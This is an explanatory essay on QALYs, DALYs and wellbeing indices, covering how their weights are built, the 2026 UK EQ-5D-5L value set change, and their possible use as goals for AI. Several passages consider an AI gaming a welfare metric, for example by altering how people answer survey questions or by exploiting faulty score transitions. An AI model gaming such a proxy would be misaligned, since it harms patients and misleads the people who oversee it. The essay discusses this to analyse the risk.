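# QALYs, DALYs and Wellbeing Indices as Goals for AI Systems

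## What are QALYs, DALYs and wellbeing indices, and how could an AI be aimed at them?

Health economists and statisticians use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) and wellbeing indices to represent how well people's lives go as a number. A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or ill health. "Wellbeing index" is a looser term for any score of how well people's lives go, whether it comes from one survey question or combines several dimensions.

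Governments and health agencies have used such numbers for decades to help decide which drugs to buy and which diseases to fight. A newer question is whether one of them could also serve as the goal of a powerful AI system, or as a test of whether such a system does good. The answer depends a good deal on how people make the numbers and what they made them for.

### One patient, scored three ways

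Ruth, an invented patient, is 70 and has heart failure. With her current care, she will live five more years in poor health. A new drug would give her seven years in somewhat better health.

To calculate Ruth's QALYs, an economist first needs a description of her health. This usually comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire covering five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The economist then converts her answers into a quality weight using a value set, a table that researchers draw up from a survey of a country's public. These surveys often use time trade-off, which asks people how many years in full health are as good as a longer period in a worse state. Weights can fall below zero for states that the public judges worse than being dead. Suppose Ruth would live five years at a weight of 0.6 without the drug, or seven years at 0.8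 with it. She would have 3 QALYs without the drug and 5.6 with it, a gain of 2.6. If the drug costs £78,000 more than her present care, its cost per QALY (extra cost divided by extra QALYs) is £30,000.

Unlike QALYs, DALYs measure lost health, so fewer is better. Each condition has a disability weight from 0 (no health loss) to 1 (equivalent to death). WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines the total as years of life lost to premature death plus years of healthy life lost to disability. Suppose Ruth's heart failure has a disability weight of 0.3 untreated and 0.1 treated. Without the drug, she loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 years to ill health and dies at 75. If the reference life table gives a 75-year-old another 14 years, she loses those too, for a total of 15.5 DALYs. With the drug, she dies at 77, losing 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 years to ill health and about 12 to early death, for a total of about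 12.7. (A real table would give slightly more than 12 years at 77, because people who reach 77 have outlived some of those who were alive at 75.) The drug therefore averts about 2.8 DALYs.

For a wellbeing score, someone asks Ruth to rate her life satisfaction, usually from 0 to 10. Her rating fell from 7 to 4 when she learned her diagnosis and has since risen to 5, although her heart is no better. Researchers use the term "adaptation" for such a partial or full return towards the earlier level. Her quality weight would have changed only if her EQ-5D answers had changed too.

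Now suppose the drug raises Ruth's life satisfaction to 6. The gain can be measured in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) defines one WELLBY as a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. The drug yields 5 WELLBYs over the five years she would have lived anyway. To count the two added years, we have to decide which score is as bad as being dead, which the definition doesn't specify. The two years add 12 WELLBYs if that score is 0, and 8 if it is 2.

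### What the measures are for

Economists designed the QALY to compare different treatments, such as a hip replacement and a cancer drug, in one unit. Its best-known user is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to fund. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making* (2026), a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes how NICE compares a treatment's cost per QALY with a threshold. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026 and has since been £25,000 to £35,000. Ruth's drug would have only just qualified under the old range and is in the middle of the new one. The briefing also cites a review of 19 high-income countries, of which 15 use QALYs in such decisions, though only England, Ireland and the Netherlands have a formal, explicit threshold.

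The DALY, by contrast, measures the total health a population loses to disease. It is used mainly in the Global Burden of Disease Study. The study's latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), estimated the world's loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, up from 2.64 billion in 2010. After adjusting for population growth and ageing, the rate fell by 12.6% over the same period. A health ministry can use such figures to see which diseases cause the most loss. Ischaemic heart disease, for example, accounted for 193 million DALYs.

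Wellbeing indices are used to judge policy and national progress, on the view that national income leaves out much of what matters. Since April 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. It also tracks ten broad dimensions of national wellbeing, including health, relationships and the places where people live, partly through objective indicators such as crime rates. HM Treasury puts a price on the WELLBY of £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At that price, a programme that raises its participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth £2,600 per person per year. The method can also value things that no health measure would pick up. In the Treasury's worked example,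 a study for a water company estimated that sewage flooding inside the home cuts life satisfaction by about half a point.

### Which idea of wellbeing each one fits

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

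The QALY is closest to measuring satisfied preferences, since its weights come from people's choices between imagined lives. The fit is loose because those choices come mostly from the general public rather than from the patients whose years are being weighted. The DALY is closer to an objective list whose only item is health. In the surveys behind its disability weights, people mostly judge which of two described persons is healthier and are not asked which life they would prefer.

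Wellbeing indices are spread across all three accounts. The questions about yesterday's happiness and anxiety are close to hedonism, and the ten national dimensions look much like an objective list. Life satisfaction is harder to place, but it probably belongs with satisfied preferences, because people judge their lives by their own standards. HM Treasury's guidance opens with the statement that wellbeing is about how people feel, yet its £13,000 figure applies only to life satisfaction, and it recommends no standard price for changes in felt emotion. So none of these measures has a headline unit for pleasure, the oldest utilitarian candidate for what matters.

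The choice between accounts of wellbeing makes little difference in ordinary medicine. A drug that eases Ruth's breathlessness makes her days more pleasant, gives her something she wants and improves her health. The accounts conflict in stranger cases, such as a sedative that would keep her content while she lost interest in her friends and her garden. A committee weighing heart drugs will rarely meet such a case, but an AI system that searches much more widely for ways to raise a score may well encounter one.

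### Objective, evaluation target, constraint

These measures appeal to AI developers because they are closer to human welfare than what developers can usually count. Developers often have to aim a system at clicks, watch time or profit, and a QALY is much closer to welfare than a click. The measures are also numerical, and they rest on published methods and extensive survey work. The latest Global Burden of Disease round drew on more than 310,000 data sources, and UK surveys have collected official wellbeing data since 1991. Each measure is still a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Ruth's EQ-5D answers, for example, are only an indication of her health, which is itself only part of her life.

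The consequences depend on how developers use the number. They can make it an objective, which the system tries to maximize. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by having it try actions and shift towards those that earn more reward, already works like this in medicine on a small scale. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the ambition as learning to make decisions that optimize patient outcomes over time. In a textbook example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the quantity to maximize is a patient's days of abstinence, and the best plan is behavioural therapy first, then therapy and medication together.

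Mathematically, the reward does not have to be abstinence. A reinforcement learner typically maximizes a sum of rewards, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, one for each period. A patient's QALYs are a sum of quality weights, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and so on, one for each year. It is therefore mathematically trivial to use the quality weights as the rewards.

A measure used only as an evaluation target is for checking an AI's results, and the AI does not aim at it. For example, a hospital might have an AI that writes discharge plans and was trained to imitate experienced doctors. A year later, researchers could compare the QALYs of its patients with those of similar patients who had ordinary plans. Because the AI never aimed at QALYs, a difference would be real evidence about how well its plans work. It is easy to lose this independence by using the same measure as the AI's objective. *Reinforcement Learning In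 Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes a small language model trained on a reward for gathering information, choosing treatments and reasoning well. The trained model then scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on that same reward. Because the reward was both objective and evaluation target, the higher score mainly shows that the training worked and is much weaker evidence that patients would fare better.

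The remaining use is as a constraint, a limit that the AI may not breach in pursuing other goals. An AI might schedule a hospital's operating theatres as cheaply as possible, but reject any schedule under which patients' expected QALYs fall below their present level. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, already uses the word in this sense. It describes constraints as external considerations that limit which options are viable, such as legal requirements and ethical standards. A constraint gives the AI no reason to raise QALYs by odd means, though it may give the AI a reason to find odd means of keeping them just above the limit.

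### Committees and optimizers

Applying these measures to AI is a problem because their designers meant them for committees. NICE recommends around 70 medicines a year, 91% of those it evaluates, so its independent committees see fewer than 80 a year. Each is a medicine that a company hopes to sell to the health service, and the committees receive evidence about its effects on patients. They also consider more than the raw QALY figure. POST explains that NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when the illness is severe enough, and accepts a cost per QALY of £100,000 to £300,000 for very rare diseases.

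General government appraisal is similar. The UK government's guidance recommends a shortlist of around five options, including carrying on as before and doing the least that would meet the aim. Officials drop options that fail on legal or ethical grounds before doing detailed calculations. They then rank the rest by social value, but under the guidance the ranking alone is not enough to decide. A flaw in the measure does limited harm in a process like this. It may put the third-best option first, but it is unlikely to lead to an abhorrent choice because nobody put one on the list.

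An AI can apply far more optimization pressure, meaning that it can search harder, and over a wider range of options, for whatever raises its score. The number of options matters, but so does what they allow the system to do. *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* (2025) describes a program that adjusts radiotherapy plans to maximize a 150-point quality score. It has only 22 permitted actions, but there are about 27 trillion possible sequences of ten. This is not especially alarming, because every sequence ends in a radiotherapy plan and the designers chose the actions from clinical experience. A more general system that could spend money, persuade people and direct laboratories would not be limited in this way. It could raise average life satisfaction by improving people's lives, or get the same score by changing how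 people answer the question.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. The UK government tells officials to check whether performance targets or payment by results would tempt people to game the system. NICE's *Glossary* describes a scheme of this general type, which pays family doctors' practices according to indicators such as the share of newly diagnosed patients they refer for certain tests. A practice can raise that share by caring for patients better, or by sending them for tests that won't help them. Most doctors have reasons besides the payment not to order many useless tests, and they have limited time to look for other ways to game the indicator. An AI whose whole objective was the indicator would have no such reasons unless its developers supplied them,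 and it could keep looking for much longer.

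## How does a QALY turn ill health into a number?

Ruth's only contribution to her quality weight of 0.6 is to tick five boxes. Members of the public who have never met her supplied most of the rest by answering a survey. Economists then multiply the weight by time, discount the result and divide the cost by it. An AI with QALYs as its goal would inherit every choice people made in these steps.

### From five answers to one weight

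The EQ-5D has two versions for adults. The EQ-5D-3L, which dates from 1990, offers three answers on each dimension, from no problems to extreme problems. The EQ-5D-5L followed in 2009 and offers five: no problems, slight, moderate, severe and extreme. Researchers write the answers as a five-digit code, so 11111 means no problems on any dimension and 55555 is the worst state the questionnaire can describe. Suppose Ruth has moderate trouble walking, none washing or dressing, severe trouble with housework and the garden, slight discomfort and slight anxiety. Her code is 31422, one of 3,125 possible codes, compared with 243 in the older version.

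The value set is a scoring table for these codes. ISPOR, the professional society for health economists, explains the scoring in *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026): start from 1 and subtract a deduction for each dimension on which the person has a problem, with larger deductions for worse problems. In symbols,

w = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅).

If the deductions for Ruth's answers were 0.08, 0, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.07 (invented figures), her weight would be 1 − 0.40 = 0.6. The formula deducts the same amount for slight anxiety whether or not the person is also in pain. This keeps the table short but may not match how people experience illness.

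### How people put a price on a state of health

Researchers set the deductions by asking members of the public to choose between imagined lives. Many dispute the decision to ask the public rather than patients. In time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks the participant to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and adjusts its length until the participant finds the two lives equally good. If 7 healthy years are as good as 10 ill ones, then 10 × w = 7 × 1, and the weight w is 0.7.

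The standard gamble uses risk of death instead of lost time. The participant can stay in the ill state for certain, or take a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0, so the gamble is worth p, and the ill state's weight is the p at which the participant finds the two options equally good. Someone who would accept at most a 30% risk of death also gives the state a weight of 0.7. The gamble tends to give higher weights than time trade-off, because many people hate risking their lives.

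In a discrete choice experiment, participants only have to pick the better of two health states. Researchers then fit a statistical model to thousands of these choices to estimate how far apart the states are in value. The estimated gap is small when participants split evenly and large when nearly all of them pick the same state. The resulting scale has no zero, so researchers need another question to fix where being dead falls on it.

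### States worse than dead

Some participants say they would rather die now than live for ten years in a severe state. They cannot name a shorter healthy life that would be equally good, because even zero healthy years seem better to them. For these cases, composite time trade-off, now the standard method for the EQ-5D-5L, adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. Participants then say how many healthy years alone, x, would be as good as the whole twenty. If w is the weight of the state, then 10 + 10w = x, so w = (x − 10)/10. A participant who answers 4 gives the state a weight of −0.6. One who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state gives it −1, the lowest weight the method allows.

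The UK's 1993 survey used a different method. Participants compared immediate death with ten years of life that began with a period in the bad state and ended in recovery. If a participant considered one bad year followed by nine healthy years equal to dying at once, the implied weight for the bad state was −9, because w + 9 = 0. The lowest possible weight was −39. A few weights that low would have outweighed everyone else's answers, so the researchers rescaled the negative weights to between 0 and −1. This turned −9 into −0.9, which no longer satisfies the original equation. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, note a related criticism that positive and negative weights may not be comparable, because the survey used a different procedure for states considered worse than death.

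Using the weights that NICE now uses, Cheng and colleagues estimated that about 1.2% of adults in private households in England have a negative weight. Each additional year such a person lives lowers the QALY total, so by the arithmetic alone an earlier death counts as a gain.

### Multiplying by time

If a question about ten years in a health state gives a weight of 0.7, one year in that state counts as 0.7 QALYs, five years as 3.5 and twenty as 14. This multiplication is valid only if people would give up the same share of their remaining life for full health, however long that life is. Someone who would give up 3 years out of 10 would also have to be willing to give up 3 months out of 10 and 15 years out of 50, and many people aren't. Some would put up with a dreadful state for a few weeks to see a grandchild born, but think a longer spell worse than death. Health economists call this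 limit "maximal endurable time". No single weight can describe a person who has one, because time in the state is worth having only up to that limit.

The order of the years also doesn't affect the sum. Five good years followed by five bad ones yield as many QALYs as the same years in reverse, although many people would much rather get better than get worse.

A subtler distortion comes from the time trade-off question, which takes years off the end of life. People who care less about distant years give those years up more readily, so their answers make the illness look worse than they think it is. For example, suppose a participant values each year 3.5% less than the one before and says that 7 healthy years equal 10 ill ones. The standard calculation gives 0.7, but the weight that fits this person's preferences is about 0.74.

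People may also answer for reasons that have little to do with the health state. A parent of young children, for example, may refuse to give up any years at all. The answers are also often rough. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues note in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* that answers in an earlier English study clustered at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Many participants were probably making rough judgements, such as "half as good" or "no better than dead", rather than the fine comparisons the method needed.

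To add up different people's QALYs, we must also assume that one person's 0.6 is worth the same as another's. Cheng and colleagues cite recent critics who doubt that choices about one's own imagined life can support comparisons between people.

These errors do limited damage when a committee compares two heart drugs, because they distort both scores in much the same way. They do more when the choice is between very different options, such as sparing a great many people a week of agony and saving a few from an early death.

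### From QALYs to a decision

Economists give later QALYs less weight than earlier ones, as they do with money. NICE's standard discount rate has long been 3.5% a year for both. At that rate, a QALY 20 years away counts as about half a QALY now. If the first year counts in full and each later year counts for 3.5% less than the one before, Ruth would have about 2.80 QALYs without the drug and 5.06 with it, so her gain falls from 2.6 to about 2.26. If the health service spends the whole £78,000 at the start, the cost per QALY rises from £30,000 to about £34,500.

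The usual defence of discounting health is that health services already discount costs. If they discounted costs alone, almost any programme would look better next year than this year, and there would never be a good time to start one. The objection is that a year of pain is just as bad in 2060 as in 2030. NICE departs from its usual discounting of costs and benefits for some potentially curative treatments, such as one for an aggressive childhood cancer, and the health service pays about 10% more for them as a result. The choice of rate would matter far more for an AI system that planned over centuries. At 3.5%, a year of healthy life a hundred years from now counts for about 3% of one today.

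A health service needs a threshold to judge whether a drug's cost per QALY is too high. In principle, the threshold should reflect what the money would otherwise buy, since a service with a fixed budget pays for a new drug by doing less of something else. In practice, politics also affects it. The UK government decided on this year's rise in NICE's range, which it announced on 1 December 2025. According to NICE (2025), the aim was to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies, and the agency expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. No government had changed the standard range since NICE's creation 26 years earlier, so inflation had been lowering its real value. Ruth's drug, at £34,500 per QALY, would have been over the old limit of £30,000 but is just under the new one of £35,000.

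### New weights for the same patients

The second British change of 2026 altered the QALYs themselves. For more than two decades NICE had relied on weights from the 1993 survey, when the EQ-5D had only three levels. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with weights based on interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 adults, held between January and September 2023, nearly all by video call. Each participant used time trade-off to value ten of 102 states, and Rowen and colleagues estimated values for the other 3,023 with a statistical model. They left out answers that participants, on looking back, said they would reconsider. NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would use the new set.

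An independent review of an earlier five-level value set for England, published in 2018, raised concerns about its data and modelling, and NICE declined to use the set, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). That set gave the worst possible state a weight of −0.285. The 1993 survey had given its own worst state −0.594, and the new set gives −0.567. Differences of method probably explain most of this swing, since the public's dread of extreme illness is unlikely to have halved and then doubled again in thirty years. Weights also differ between countries. Hungary's value set goes down to −0.848, according to *Psychometric properties of four FACE-Q Aesthetics scales*, a study of cosmetic patients that used it.

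The old and new UK sets have nearly the same lowest value, but the states in between generally score higher in the new one. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) puts the average across all possible states at 0.137 in the old set and 0.322 in the new one. The old weights were so low partly because the 1993 model subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with at least one dimension at its worst level, which is true of 211 of the 243 states. Real populations show a smaller shift in the same direction. When Cheng and colleagues scored answers from 7,169 English adults, the average was 0.891 on the new weights and 0.833 after conversion to the old ones.

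To see what the switch would do to decisions, Biz and colleagues reopened the economic models behind 39 past NICE decisions. They replaced each old weight with its estimated new equivalent, using data from about 50,000 people who had answered both versions of the questionnaire. They left the costs and the survival estimates alone. NICE summarizes the results as medians:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
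|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Non-cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Non-cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Ruth's example illustrates the pattern. Her original gain of 2.6 QALYs, before discounting, has two parts. Her five existing years improve from 0.6 to 0.8, which is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 QALY, and she lives two more years at 0.8, which is worth 1.6. Suppose new weights raise 0.6 to 0.72 and 0.8 to 0.86 (again invented, but in the direction of the real change). The extra years are then worth more, 2 × 0.86 = 1.72, but the improvement is worth less, 5 × 0.14 = 0.7, because the two states are closer together. A drug that only kept people alive would look better on the new weights, and a drug that only relieved symptoms would look 30% less effective. Ruth's drug does both, and its total gain falls slightly, to 2.42 QALYs.

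The effect on the third group easily outweighs the higher threshold. Suppose a psoriasis cream cost £25,000 per QALY on the old weights, in the middle of the old range. If that figure rose by the median for its group, the cream would now cost about £39,700 per QALY, which is above even the new range. A cancer drug at £34,000 per QALY, previously too expensive, would fall to about £29,900.

The direction of the effect follows from the two sets of weights, but how many patients will lose out is less clear. Biz and colleagues chose their cases by hand, and the third group contains only 11 decisions. NICE adds that most of those medicines brought very small QALY gains, so a small change in the gain or the price can move the cost per QALY a lot. If a drug costs £500 more than the alternative and yields 0.02 extra QALYs, a 37% cut in the gain raises its cost per QALY from £25,000 to nearly £40,000,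 and a discount of £185 per patient brings it back to £25,000. NICE expects no significant loss of access, based on confidential price data. But Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the drug industry's trade body checked 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose some medicines or face restrictions on them. Outsiders can't check NICE's price data, and drug companies have an interest in generous rules, so the effect on access will remain uncertain until NICE makes new decisions.

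The conditions in the third group included migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, eczema and psoriasis. NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) reviewed a further set of recent appraisals of treatments that don't extend life and added asthma, multiple sclerosis, endometriosis and hearing loss, among others. NICE accepts that the change is likely to fall disproportionately on disabled people.

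The relative weights of the five dimensions changed too. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the research organization Office of Health Economics (OHE), reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less. Pain still counts for the most. Perhaps people in Britain take mental health more seriously than they did in 1993, but OHE cautions that the new questionnaire and interview method may account for part of the difference. Biz and colleagues show that some pairs of health states have also swapped rank, so a patient who moves from one to the other can score higher on one set of weights and lower on the other.

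OHE also notes that the new weights favour drugs that extend life, including for cancer patients near the end of life. Yet when researchers ask people how the health service should set priorities for dying patients, many prefer improving the remaining months to adding more. OHE's explanation is that people say what they would want for themselves in time trade-off exercises, and what they would want for everyone in the other studies. Only the time trade-off answers are used to calculate QALYs.

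So a new table reordered NICE's priorities although no patient's health had changed. NICE calls the new weights a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. They are certainly more recent, and the study behind them had much stricter quality control, but Cheng and colleagues point out that there is no external standard for judging their accuracy. NICE's committees know about the change, and NICE is briefing them on who might lose. An AI that maximized QALYs would simply start moving money from skin disease to cancer when someone replaced the table. If a hospital's AI had made patients more comfortable without lengthening their lives, its measured benefit could drop by a third when the table changed.

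The old arithmetic also sometimes raised a patient's score when their health got worse. Until August, NICE used a statistical formula to convert five-level answers into the old weights. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues checked all 12,500 ways a patient can get one level worse on one dimension in *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*. Under the formula, 1,425 of these changes raised the score, but none do under the new weights. The fault mattered little to committees that compared averages over many patients, but a system that searched for any way to raise the score could have found and used all 1,425.

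### What five questions leave out

The EQ-5D covers "your health today", so someone with migraine who fills it in between attacks may truthfully report no problems. In Cheng and colleagues' five-level sample, 44.6% of the English adults reported no problems on any dimension (code 11111), which gives a weight of 1. Their weight cannot rise any further, even if they are lonely or worn out.

The EQ-5D questionnaire does not cover loneliness or exhaustion, among other things. The group that owns it has developed a broader instrument, the EQ-HWB, whose short form asks about both, as well as about cognition and control over one's life. The full version also covers relationships and autonomy, according to *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes*. Some researchers instead add "bolt-on" questions to the EQ-5D. NICE lets companies use other measures when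 they can show that the EQ-5D responds poorly to a condition. It does not use the adult questionnaire as a standard for children.

The five answers also describe only the person who gives them. NICE can count a treatment's effects on family carers, but it reports that only 25 of its technology appraisals up to 2022, 4% of the total, had included carers' quality of life. If Ruth's daughter had given up her job to look after her mother, the calculation would most likely have left the daughter out.

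## How does a DALY measure lost health?

To add up the health that a whole population loses, epidemiologists need a standard for how long and how healthily people could have lived. The DALY formula counts the shortfall from that standard:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

"Disability" here means any loss of health, however short, so a week of flu counts.

Suppose Paul develops a lung disease at 40 and dies of it at 60. The disease has a disability weight of 0.2, and the reference life table gives a 60-year-old 30 more years. Paul's 20 years of illness count as 20 × 0.2 = 4 years lived with disability, and his death adds 30 years of life lost, for a total of 34 DALYs.

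The Global Burden of Disease Study counts lost health by calendar year instead of following each person through life. For each year, its researchers multiply the number of people living with a condition by its disability weight, and the number of deaths at each age by the years the table gives for that age. Paul would add 0.2 to the world's total in each year of his illness and 30 in the year he died. When someone has two conditions, the researchers multiply together the fractions of full health that each condition would leave. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the combined weight is 0.44 rather than 0.5. *The burden of brain disorders in Norway* explains that this keeps a person with many illnesses from getting a weight above 1.

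*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* attributes 1.81 billion of the 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 to early death and 990 million to living in ill health. Different diseases dominate each part. Only 10 million of the 193 million DALYs from ischaemic heart disease come from living with it. Low back pain kills almost nobody but causes 70.4 million years lived with disability, more than any other condition. Depressive disorders (56.0 million) and anxiety disorders (55.4 million) come next. The figure for ill health is much less certain than the one for early death, because cases of conditions such as back pain are harder to count than deaths and need a disability weight. Its 95% uncertainty interval is 756 million to 1.28 billion, compared with 1.78 to 1.84 billion for early death.

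### An ideal lifespan

The reference life table lists how many more years a person of each age could expect to live in very good conditions. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994), which set out the technical basis of the DALY, used a model table with a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men. The current table comes from the longest life expectancies observed in any population of more than 5 million. Actual life expectancy worldwide was 73.3 years in 2023, according to WHO estimates in *Public health round-up*.

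So the table describes an ideal rather than a forecast. Even if 60-year-olds in Paul's country usually live another 16 years, his death counts as 30 lost years. If researchers used local forecasts instead, the same death would count for less in a poor country than in a rich one, and bad health care would make a country's deaths look less serious.

However, the table overstates what anyone gains when a death is prevented. Suppose doctors save Paul at 60, when the table gives him 30 more years, and he dies of something else at 70, when it gives him 21. His death then counts as 21 lost years instead of 30, so the rescue has averted 9 DALYs, minus any from ill health in his last decade. Anyone who looked only at the year of the rescue would credit the doctors with all 30. Developers who used one year's DALYs as the evaluation target would overrate an AI system in the same way, because the remaining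 21 would appear in a later year's figures.

### How a condition gets its weight

Murray sorted conditions into six classes of severity and gave each class a weight. For the 1996 edition of the study, a panel of ten health experts judged 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The panel relied partly on person trade-offs, which compare groups of different sizes. A panel member might think that giving another year of life to 1,000 healthy people is as good as giving it to 1,250 people with a certain condition. A year with the condition is then worth 1,000/1,250 = 0.8 of a healthy year, so the disability weight is 0.2. Critics objected that the panel was too small and that the question made experts decide whose lives were more worth extending.

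Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) replaced both in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They gave members of the public short, plain descriptions of two people and asked which was healthier. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*. As in a discrete choice experiment, the more participants agreed on which person was healthier, the further apart the weights for the two people's conditions were.

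People with no schooling could answer these questions, though not very reliably. When 7,810 participants saw the same pair twice in one survey, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Such errors matter less in a data set with hundreds of thousands of answers.

Here too, the comparisons alone don't show where death falls on the scale. To place it, the 2012 team asked some of the web participants to compare health programmes. If preventing 1,000 deaths seems as great a benefit as preventing 4,000 cases of a lifelong condition, the condition's weight is 0.25. These questions covered only 30 conditions, and 93% of the web participants had higher education. The European surveys included the same kind of questions, but a separate analysis suggested that the answers were not valid, so the 2015 team kept the 2012 placement of death. The weight of illness relative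 to death, which affects every DALY total, therefore depends on answers about 30 conditions from a self-selected group of internet users.

The 2015 study produced 235 weights, including these:

| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 |
| Severe episode of depression | 0.658 |
| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.540 |
| Migraine, during an attack | 0.441 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 |
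| Blindness | 0.187 |
| Severe heart failure | 0.179 |
| Infertility, with no previous child | 0.008 |

The weight for blindness is surprisingly low, at less than half the weight for migraine. The migraine weight applies only during attacks, so most people with migraine lose less health over a year than a blind person does. In an older set of weights, blindness was 0.60. Salomon and colleagues think the fall may partly reflect the question respondents were asked, because a blind person can be healthy in most respects even if blindness makes life much harder.

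Small changes in wording can also change a weight a lot. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in 2012. The 2015 team added to the description that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. An operation that restored hearing would therefore have averted six and a half times as many DALYs under the new wording. The weight for treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when its description mentioned incontinence. The new descriptions are surely better, but nobody knows how many other conditions' weights would change as much if their descriptions gained a sentence.

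There is some evidence that the weights suit the whole world. In the 2012 surveys, each country's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the common view that judgements of disability vary widely between cultures, but acknowledged that the short descriptions may have left out details people would disagree about. Only the web survey included questions about death, so the results don't show whether people in Tanzania and the United States would trade illness against death in the same way. Individual weights can also differ a good deal even when the overall correlation is high. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues surveyed 37,318 people in Japan for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* (2021), and 55 of the 226 weights they could compare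 differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two.

### The old rules about age and time

Murray's DALY also adjusted each year for the person's age and for how far away it was. A year at age x counted in proportion to

x × e^(−0.04x),

which is highest at 25. A year at age 5 or 70 counted for a little less than half as much as a year at 25. Murray's reason was that children and old people depend on adults, so an illness in the middle of life harms more people than the patient. A discount rate of 3% a year then shrank distant losses. On its own, discounting would reduce Paul's 30 lost years to about 20, and the 80 years that a baby might lose to about 30. With both adjustments, and with each loss discounted from the year it begins, Paul's 34 DALYs become about 16.5.

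In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, Anand and Hanson (1997) judged the implications of both age weighting and discounting unacceptable. Murray's argument for age weighting is hard to limit to age. If a year counts for more because other people depend on the person living it, a surgeon's year should presumably count for more than that of someone without a job or a family. Discounting is also harder to defend for DALYs than for QALYs, because a measure of disease burden includes no costs that health would have to be discounted to match.

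The Global Burden of Disease Study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition, published in December 2012. This shifted the totals towards children. With discounting alone, the baby's death counts for about one and a half times as much as Paul's (30 against 20), and without it, more than two and a half times as much (80 against 30).

### Why a DALY averted is not a QALY gained

A disability weight looks like a quality weight subtracted from 1, but the two come from different questions and different respondents, so a DALY averted is not equivalent to a QALY gained. People in a time trade-off say what they would give up to avoid a health state themselves, while people in the DALY surveys say who is healthier. The UK value set uses answers from UK adults, and the disability weights pool answers from nine countries and the web.

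Ruth's quality weight depends on her questionnaire answers, while her disability weight depends on her diagnosis and its severity. Another patient with the same grade of heart failure would get the same disability weight, even if she managed much better at home than Ruth. Quality weights can also fall below zero for states considered worse than death, but DALYs don't allow for such states because a disability weight can't rise above 1.

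Ruth's original disability weights, 0.3 without the drug and 0.1 with it, were invented. The 2015 weights are 0.179 for severe heart failure and 0.072 for moderate. If the drug moved her from severe to moderate, the improvement in her five existing years would avert 5 × 0.107, or about 0.5 DALYs, and add 1 QALY. Her two extra years would avert about 1.8 DALYs or add 1.6 QALYs. Feeling better therefore makes up more than a third of the drug's benefit in QALYs but only about a quarter in DALYs. The size of this gap is only illustrative because her quality weights are still invented, but a health service that switched from one unit to the other could well buy different drugs.

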